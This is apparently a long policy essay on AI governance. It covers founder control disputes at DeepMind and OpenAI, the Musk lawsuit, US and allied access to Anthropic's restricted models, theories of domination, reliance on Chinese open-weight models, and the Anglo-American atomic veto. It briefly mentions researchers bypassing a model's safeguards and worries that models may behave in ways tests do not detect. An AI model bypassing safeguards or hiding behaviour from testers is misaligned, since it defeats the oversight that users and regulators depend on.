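Founders of AI laboratories have had to choose between wealth and control, and two of the resulting disputes are unusually well documented. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and then spent years asking for more independence. OpenAI's founders set up their laboratory in 2015 partly to keep Google and DeepMind from winning the AI race, and two years later they fell out over who would control it.

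### The sale of DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, for $400 million, according to Sifted, though other reports put the price higher. DeepMind also gained access to Google's money and hardware, and for years it was free to do long-term research. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages released mostly in litigation, includes a 2018 email from Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI research at Tesla. He put DeepMind's operating costs for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting compute. At that rate, Google would have spent more on running DeepMind in two years than the $400 million it paid to buy it.

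DeepMind's founders wanted control as well as money. 9to5Google, drawing on a profile in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that DeepMind and Google signed the year before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build.

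On paper this was a very large control right, but it covered a technology that did not yet exist. In the meantime, Google owned DeepMind and set its budget. DeepMind also declined to say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge how independent it was.

The founders kept negotiating with Google for years. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). According to The Verge, the founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were working on. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left ethical review of DeepMind's work to a board made up mostly of Google executives.

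By 2021 DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They could have refused to sell in 2014, but Google now owned the laboratory and was covering its large losses. They could threaten to resign, but would have had to leave the hardware and models behind.

In April 2023 Google announced it would merge DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman. Engineers quoted in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) worried that the barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

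Much of this history comes from unnamed insiders, and it is not publicly known whether the ethics board still has its claim on AGI. But the founders clearly got the money and resources, while their practical autonomy lasted only as long as Google allowed it.

### Why OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He later testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for worrying that AI would wipe out humans (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

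These fears are about domination and values, and neither man mentioned lost profits. Under their first plan, which fitted these fears, a non-profit would own the technology, a board of five would decide unclear cases, and researchers' pay would not depend on what they built.

Researchers gave up some money to join OpenAI. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, while OpenAI's founding team received $275,000 each plus a little Y Combinator stock. The pay was still good, and Altman proposed raising everyone's salary when he heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers.

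The founders also disliked money with conditions. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million if it helped promote Microsoft's products. Musk objected, and wrote that not looking like Microsoft's marketing arm was worth far more than $50 million. Microsoft dropped the condition.

### Equity, board seats and the chief executive's post

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more compute than donations could buy, and they began planning a for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, wrote down what two of the other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted. They seemed willing to give Musk nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one fixed demand was a guarantee that no single person would ever have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied within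 minutes that this was very annoying and that they should go start a company.

The talks continued anyway. In early September Musk seemed unwilling to accept less than 50% to 60% of the equity, and he also wanted to be chief executive. According to DW, Altman later testified that Musk first wanted 90% and later lowered his demand, but that it "always was a majority". OpenAI (2024) adds in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk said he did not care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

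On 13 September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

| Size of board | Musk's seats | Other founders' seats | Remaining seats | Musk's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 57% |
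| 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

Musk suggested that each new board member would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two directors could block an appointment, so Musk's four could have kept the board at seven, and his majority with it, for as long as he liked. The other founders could also block appointments, but that would only have preserved his majority. Musk was sketching the plan late at night and said he was very tired, so he may not have intended this. Even so, the plan had a commitment problem, because he would have given up control only if he still wanted to when the time came.

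Altman testified that he did not expect Musk to step back, because in his experience the leaders of successful start-ups rarely give up power (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He also told the jury that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. When the founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said perhaps he should pass control to his children, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman, as a defendant, had good reason to tell the story this way. Musk answered that new investment would have diluted his stake over time, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

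Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said they were so keen to work with Musk that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they would not build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk was worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they thought it made no sense to guard against that by making it possible for Musk to create one. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

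Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in the email that they had not pressed the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" So the prospect of wealth eased their fear for a few weeks, until they thought seriously about what would follow if the company succeeded.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had firmly committed to staying.

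### Who accepted money without control

Early in 2018, Musk argued that OpenAI could compete with Google only by attaching itself to Tesla. The team did not want to work there, and he left the board in February.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would own any returns above that. The cap amounted to a profit pledge written into the company's structure. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

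Outside investors accepted these terms. Zilis had reported in 2018 that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest with returns capped at 50 times their investment, just to gain access. They wanted a return or a business relationship, and they could get both without control.

OpenAI offered Musk equity in the new company, but he declined and asked Altman to say publicly that Musk had no financial interest in it. When Musk saw in October 2022 that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion, he called it a "bait and switch". Altman offered him equity again, but in March 2023 Musk founded a competitor, xAI. His reasons for refusing equity are unclear, though he may have objected to ownership without control. In 2022, Zilis was unsure whether he minded having no stock or disliked OpenAI's direction. Unlike the investors, Altman ran OpenAI but said in 2022 that he had never held equity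 in it.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity he had given $38 million. He testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to the two men "stealing the charity" to enrich themselves, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

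On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, unanimously rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI after about two hours. It found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Musk had three years to sue, so the two sides disputed when the alleged wrong had happened. Musk dated it to 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

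Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). There is no public sign that the appeals court has ruled.

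The case shows why it is risky for a trailing party to rely on a mission statement. Musk's donations gave him neither shares nor a lasting seat on the board. When he disagreed with how OpenAI was changing, he could only go to court, and the court did not rule on the merits of his main complaint.

### Was it ordinary ambition?

A more cynical reading is that the founders wanted to run the most important company in the world and that talking about humanity's future made this ambition sound better. Musk wanted a majority stake, the top job and later a merger with his own company. One commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* guesses that if Page had never insulted Musk, Musk would have found some other reason to build AGI himself, and adds that such people seldom seriously consider joining someone else's project to improve it. DeepMind's founders may have had similar motives. *Book review*, a discussion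 of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, describes Hassabis as identifying with Ender Wiggin, a fictional boy who plays a pivotal role in a war with aliens.

Some evidence suggests that the founders' fear of a dictatorship was sincere. They expressed it in private emails years before any lawsuit, and Sutskever and Brockman risked losing Musk's money by raising it. Some of the researchers had turned down much higher pay. Ambition and sincere worry can also exist in the same person, and Musk probably had a lot of both.

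Money would not satisfy the founders under either reading, but the difference matters for power-sharing. An arrangement in which nobody has absolute control should satisfy someone who fears a dictator, but someone who wants to be in charge will still object. Musk's behaviour in 2017 fits both descriptions. He was annoyed when asked for a guarantee against one-person control, yet two weeks later he proposed a board on which his share of the votes would eventually fall to 25%.

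### Shares and board seats between rival laboratories

Two laboratories could try to reduce the fear by swapping shares. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 100, of which 40 is profit and 60 is control. If each laboratory gives the other a tenth of its shares, without votes, the winner keeps 36 of the profit and all of the control, and the loser receives 4. The gap between winning and losing falls from 100 to 92. Even if they swap half their shares and so split the profit equally, the gap is still 60.

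Something like this already exists in one direction. Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic has not stopped it from developing competing models.

A seat on the rival's board would provide only a little influence. Musk called 25% of the votes his "min comfort level", whereas one seat on a board of seven carries 14%. The director would also owe loyalty to the rival, and would normally have to leave the room when the board discussed how to beat the director's own laboratory. Zilis faced a mild version of this problem in 2018, when she was considering a seat on OpenAI's board while working for Musk's companies. She decided that an informal advisory role was better because of possible conflicts of interest. A director who stayed in the room would learn how far ahead the rival was, and that knowledge may make a race more dangerous.

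American competition law also restricts shared control much more than shared profits. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, a company may buy shares in a competitor purely as an investment if the purchase is unlikely to reduce competition substantially. But the act bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions for small firms and firms that compete very little. Enforcement agencies also apply this rule when a company has different people represent it on both boards. In July 2024 Microsoft gave up even its non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board while regulators were examining the companies' partnership.

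Paying a rival laboratory to stop would be riskier still. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the Supreme Court considered two companies that sold revision courses for the bar exam. One had agreed to leave Georgia to the other in return for $100 per student and a share of revenue. The court held the agreement unlawful on its face. Laboratories might answer that their agreement was for safety, but in 1978 the court rejected a similar defence from engineers, who claimed that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. Private laboratories would therefore probably need a new law to make such a deal, whereas two governments could make one by treaty.

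A full merger would remove the rivalry. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors then received nothing. Competition authorities could try to block a merger between two leading laboratories. The founders would also have to agree on who would run the combined company, a question OpenAI's own founders could not settle in 2017.

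## Access to AI that the owner can withdraw

A trailing party that has no say in the leading laboratory may still be able to use its models. This could be worth more than cash, because a strong model might help a country repair its networks or run its hospitals. But the owner normally keeps the model on servers it controls and can withdraw access at any time. Several of America's allies abruptly lost access in 2026.

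### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. Attackers could use the same ability to break into networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software first. It promised up to $100 million of free use, after which the partners and other organisations would pay.

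All eleven partners were American. The Decoder reported that Britain was running its own tests within about a week, while authorities in the European Union had almost no access to the model. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have access, partly to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).

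By mid-May, the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to the company's most advanced cybersecurity model. In *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Schaefer (2026) describes the anger this caused in the European Parliament, where one member said Europe could not call itself autonomous if Washington decided which models it could see. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, gave the less political explanation that Britain's AI Security Institute had a record of testing models well, while the EU's AI Office was still unproven. OpenAI was sharing its cybersecurity model with EU authorities, so the EU was not entirely dependent on one supplier.

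The American government also had a say in who got access. The Next Web reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos (*White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). On 2 June, after more talks with the American government and others, Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times, listed NATO, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among them.

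### The order of 12 June

A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreigner inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

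The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its later tests showed several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Washington had never before used what some called its "kill switch" over foreign access to AI. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

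Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. More than 100 "trusted" American organisations had already received permission to use the more powerful Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). ENISA had lost its invitation because of the order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It got access only in September (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

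The general shutdown suggests that US allies would get little notice before losing access to AI. It is weak evidence that the US government wants to use AI to coerce them, because it lasted less than three weeks and affected Americans too.

Providers can cut off ordinary cloud services just as abruptly. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

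Withdrawing chips is slower. In April 2025, the American government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, then said in July that it would grant those licences. In between, Chinese companies had trouble buying new H20s, but the ones they had already installed kept working.

### The kindly master

Many of the countries that lost Fable 5 were on good terms with the United States. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason why good terms may not be enough. He considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly not free, because the master could interfere at any moment without asking anyone. He therefore defines freedom as non-domination, the absence of such a power over you, rather than as the absence of interference.

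A master's power affects a slave even if the master never uses it. The slave cannot plan with confidence, has to watch the master's moods, and learns to flatter him and avoid subjects that annoy him. A country whose hospitals run on a foreign AI model might similarly keep quiet about the owner's foreign policy, even if the owner has never threatened it.

Pettit also thinks interference can occur without domination. A fair law limits what citizens can do, but it does not dominate them if they control how the state makes and applies it. By this reasoning, a strict treaty limit on AI may leave a country freer than a free AI subscription would, if the country helped write the limit and can contest how others apply it.

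Pettit's 2010 article *A Republican Law of Peoples* extended the idea to relations between states. Other states, multinational companies and international bodies can all dominate a state. Pettit is mainly concerned with states that represent their citizens, since protecting a dictator from foreign pressure may only help him dominate his own people. An autocratic government in an AI race would therefore have a weaker moral claim to non-domination, but it would have the same practical reason to distrust an offer from the race's leader.

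### Dependence, power and arbitrariness

The political theorist Frank Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) that domination has three factors and gets worse as each increases. The first is dependence, which he measures by how much the weaker party would lose by leaving the relationship. The second is an imbalance of power. The third is arbitrariness, meaning that no effective rules or procedures known to everyone involved constrain how the stronger party uses its power.

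A country that receives a yearly AI payout can leave the arrangement easily at first, but leaving gets harder as its budget comes to rely on the money. A country with a subsidised subscription would also have to rebuild whatever its hospitals, banks and ministries have built around the model. The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside, according to figures Nolan cites, so leaving would be very expensive for it.

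The imbalance of power depends on what the country can do in return. A small country could complain or refuse to pay. The EU has more leverage because it can regulate companies that want to sell there. In May a Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure to get access to Mythos if needed, IAPP reported. ENISA got access the month after those powers began, but the end of the export controls and continuing negotiations may explain that equally well.

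Arbitrariness is the factor a leader could reduce most easily. A contract could list the only grounds for suspension, require six months' notice and let a neutral court settle disputes. The June order included none of these protections. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter did not give details of the security concern, and argues that the government should block models only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's own choices were also hard to predict. The Next Web noted that the company had not explained how it decided which early users kept Mythos Preview after the order. In October, however, Anthropic opened three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

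Lovett and Pettit disagree about whether rules are enough. Lovett holds that strict, predictable rules reduce domination no matter who wrote them, while Pettit also requires that the people subject to a power share control over it. If Lovett is right, a leader could relieve much of the fear with a good contract. On Pettit's view, the recipient also needs a say in writing and changing that contract, which is a control right.

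### How a larger payment can deepen dependence

Suppose a country's government raises and spends $100 billion a year, and the leader in the AI race adds a payout of $2 billion. If the leader makes an unwelcome demand, the government can refuse and lose about 2% of its budget.

Now suppose the payout is $30 billion. The government hires teachers, cuts taxes and closes its AI laboratory, which no longer seems worth the expense. If the payments stopped, it would lose $30 billion a year, plus perhaps $10 billion in the first year for emergency loans and layoffs. In that first year, it would be better off accepting any demand that cost it less than $40 billion, whereas with the smaller payout it would have refused anything above $2 billion. The larger payout makes the country much richer, but it also gives the leader twenty times as much leverage over it.

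A cautious government could save most of the money. If it spent $10 billion a year and saved $20 billion, it would have $100 billion after five years. If the payments then stopped, these savings could sustain the same spending for another ten years. The government would still lose income, but it would have time to adjust and would not have to dismiss anyone. A single payment at the start would give the leader even less leverage.

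A country cannot store up access to the leader's AI model for use after the owner withdraws it. A bigger subsidy for that access encourages more organisations to use the model, takes customers from local developers and gives engineers less reason to learn how to build models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, found a pattern consistent with this in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large AI models. Papers whose authors acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use models with downloadable weights. Donated hardware and time on supercomputers were associated with more use of such models, and with more work that modified or built on them.

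In the Global South, the share of these papers that relied on models available only through a company's interface rose from 0.4% to 10%. This reliance was lowest in China, which had the highest share of public funding. These associations cannot establish that credits cause dependence, since researchers who already prefer closed models may be the ones who apply for credits. But they suggest that donors should care about the form of their help as well as its value.

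### Does an unlikely threat matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account. They think a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions that person could perform, and therefore on how likely other people are to prevent them. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who lives near a village and could easily rule it, but prefers to be left alone. If there is practically no chance that the giant will interfere, Kramer sees no reason to call the villagers unfree. On this view, an AI subscription from a reliable ally would not threaten the recipient's freedom, however easily the ally could cancel it.

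Pettit replies that this makes it too easy to become free. A slave could lower the chance of interference by flattering the master, but it seems absurd to say that this makes him freer. Carter and Kramer answer that a slave who must flatter can speak his mind or keep the master's favour but not both, so he has lost a combination of actions. Their account can therefore explain most of what is bad about having a kindly master without counting the master's unused power as a loss of freedom in itself.

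Pettit's supporters can still object that the slave's options depend on someone else's goodwill. Philosophers have not settled this argument, but it matters less for an AI bargain because a cut-off is fairly likely in a serious dispute between rivals. Both accounts therefore imply that a trailing state would lose freedom by relying on the leader's model.

The accounts differ more about allies, for whom the chance of a cut-off is hard to estimate. Before June 2026, an estimate based on past behaviour would have been near zero. Small chances also add up over a long agreement. A country that faces a 2% chance of a cut-off each year faces a 33% chance over 20 years, which could worry even a government that does not accept Pettit's philosophy.

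### Four forms of access

Dennis and colleagues group user applications, programming interfaces and open-source models together as ways of sharing access to AI systems. The table shows that the owner can withdraw some of these far more easily than others. It also includes two ways of sharing compute.

| Form of access | How the owner can withdraw it | Likely speed | What the country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
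| Subscription to a model | Close the account | Minutes or hours | Its data and the work already done |
| Rented compute abroad | End the service | Hours or days | Its own models, if it has copies elsewhere |
| Chips on home soil | Refuse new chips, repairs and software updates | Months or years | Working chips that slowly become outdated |
| Downloaded weights | Refuse later versions | It cannot recall the copy | The model, for as long as it has compute to run it |

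A country that has a model's weights but too little compute may have to rent foreign data centres, whose owners can cut off access. Chips inside the country are also safe only if the seller cannot turn them off remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip contained a hidden way to do this, and Nvidia denied that it did.

This kind of independence also fades. A downloaded model will work as well in three years as it does today, but rivals will have better ones by then. To stay independent, a country must be able to get or make new chips and models. Dividing compute equally between two powers (an idea that comes up again with plans for a joint laboratory) would do more to preserve independence than selling some chips.

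The forms of access that are hardest to withdraw are also the most dangerous to share. When Anthropic learned of the weakness in Fable 5, it could train a new filter and apply it to every user at once. Nobody can impose a filter on weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so open weights also bring proliferation. A leader may keep the power to withdraw access out of sincere concern for safety, but the recipient may still fear that power for the reasons Pettit gives.

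Using that power can also harm the leader. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the June order might discourage foreign governments and companies from building on American AI. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan much the same, adding that the order might increase American leverage only in the short term. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Its wider technology plans would need an estimated €422 billion over a decade, and the Commission has not settled who would pay.

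### American fears about Chinese models

The United States also fears depending on a rival's AI. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that these models were already widely used because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They also concluded that the United States had no competitive open alternative at that price, and that China was distributing its models to make other countries dependent.

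The chairmen compared this with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it worked and was affordable. Congress later had to fund a programme of about $5 billion to replace it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen warned that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

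The travel company Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that these include an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The models run on servers in the United States, and Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore cannot cut off Airbnb's access by closing an account.

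In Lovett's terms, Airbnb may depend on the model, but Alibaba has little power to take it away because the weights can be downloaded. Alibaba could still stop releasing new versions, which would cause users to fall behind, or start charging for them once customers find it hard to switch. The committees say that this charging has begun. They also worry that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect, which downloading the weights would not prevent. This worry is closer to Putin's fear of covert influence than to his fear of a foreign off-switch.

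The investigation has a political purpose, and the committees' press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), describes companies as becoming "addicted". *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American firms. Still, the United States, the leading AI country, is uneasy about a rival's model even when it is free and nobody can withdraw it, so it would be odd to expect China to feel safer with an American subscription.

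### Mutual dependence in the chip supply chain

A country that depends on the leader's AI is safer if the leader also depends on that country for something. The chip supply chain provides several examples. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory that AI processors need. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

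China used this position in October 2025, when it announced much wider controls on rare-earth exports. President Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100% in response. Within about three weeks the two governments agreed to a truce, in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a recent extension of its own export restrictions. Each side could hurt the other, and this leverage gave China more protection than Europe's complaints about Mythos seem to have provided in June.

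In Lovett's terms, mutual dependence leaves a country as dependent as before but reduces the imbalance of power. It is an imperfect guarantee. A government can cut off a model in an afternoon, while a halt to exports of chip-making machines or rare earths may take months to do serious damage, because factories have stocks and existing machines keep running. Each side also has a reason to end its own dependence while preserving the other's. The United States is paying for chip factories and mines at home, and China is trying to build its own chip-making machines.

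Most of the countries with the strongest positions in the supply chain are also American allies. Washington has pressed the Netherlands for years to restrict what ASML sells to China, and it has some leverage because ASML's machines contain American parts. China cannot count on Dutch or Taiwanese companies to retaliate on its behalf, and most poorer countries supply nothing the leader needs. If the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage, it might no longer need to worry about retaliation from anyone.

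Bostrom's proposal to give several countries cryptographic keys to the leader's data centres would deliberately create mutual dependence. Enough key-holders acting together could stop the leader's AI about as quickly as the leader could cut off theirs, without also stopping the world's supply of magnets. The leader would have to accept that foreigners could switch off its most valuable technology, a risk its own customers already face with the AI it supplies.

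## The British veto over the atomic bomb, 1943 to 1948

From August 1943 until Britain gave up the right in January 1948, the United States needed British consent to use an atomic bomb against another country. This is the closest any leader has come to giving a trailing party a veto over its most powerful technology. But Britain had only a signed promise and could not physically stop the United States from using the bomb.

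### How Britain fell behind

In 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, argued that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would make an extremely powerful bomb. A committee of British scientists worked out how to build one, and by September 1941 Winston Churchill and his military chiefs had decided to try. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Britain was the first state to make this decision. Meanwhile, two of President Roosevelt's chief science advisers had wondered whether American research should continue.

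Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. The British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, had already warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. He wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy". Pettit made a similar point about the kindly master half a century later, but Cherwell was writing about a friendly country.

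A year later the Americans had launched the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot enrichment plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called Britain's early research "a dwindling asset". The Americans were now reluctant to let the British join. According to the State Department's *List of Papers*, Churchill asked Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins in March 1943 for a reply about working together, and the British foreign secretary was still asking in April. Britain had missed the chance to do what Bostrom and colleagues argue rivals should do, which is agree to share before anyone knows who will win.

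Churchill's motives went beyond the war. He told the American science adviser Vannevar Bush that unless Britain and the United States worked together, Germany or Russia might win the race and use the weapon for blackmail, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

### What the two leaders agreed

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces its terms:

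- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to anyone else without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what share Britain got of any commercial advantages after the war. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair.

A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the work programme and allocate scarce materials. Scientists in the same field would exchange information fully, but they would share information about large plants, which Britain lacked, only as the committee approved.

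The agreement therefore gave Britain generous control rights but was vague about money, the reverse of most proposals for an AI payout. It was also secret, and Roosevelt never submitted it to Congress. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a further paper, which promised full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt told no one in his government about it, and after his death American officials had to ask for a copy. Churchill sent a photograph with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

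### British consent in July 1945

On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and the committee took note (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1945). Hymans (2009) points out in *Britain and Hiroshima* that this consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further targets the Americans might choose.

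Britain's official historians concluded that ministers thought their opinion hardly mattered and hoped that compliance would win them cooperation after the war. Hymans replies that several senior officials had doubts but Churchill gave them no chance to press their concerns. Anderson was deeply concerned about using the bomb. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to the American secretary of war on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

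Churchill refused to brief his full cabinet or his chiefs of staff on the project. When Anderson asked him to tell more people, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, had known nothing about the weapon.

Britain never refused consent, so nobody can tell whether the Americans would have obeyed a refusal. But the episode shows that a veto is of little use when almost nobody on the holder's side knows enough to argue for using it. A state with a veto over an AI project would need its own technical staff, access to the leader's plans and enough time to debate them.

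### How Britain lost the veto

In November 1945, President Truman signed a memorandum with Attlee and the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this entitled Britain to American help with plants to make plutonium, the other material used in atomic bombs. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science, as Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. American negotiators also worried that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which might make it public.

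Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. It severely restricted the sharing of atomic information with any foreign country, and the maximum penalty was death. Congress did not know that the act conflicted with the Quebec Agreement. Churchill later said McMahon had told him there would have been no act if senators had seen the agreement.

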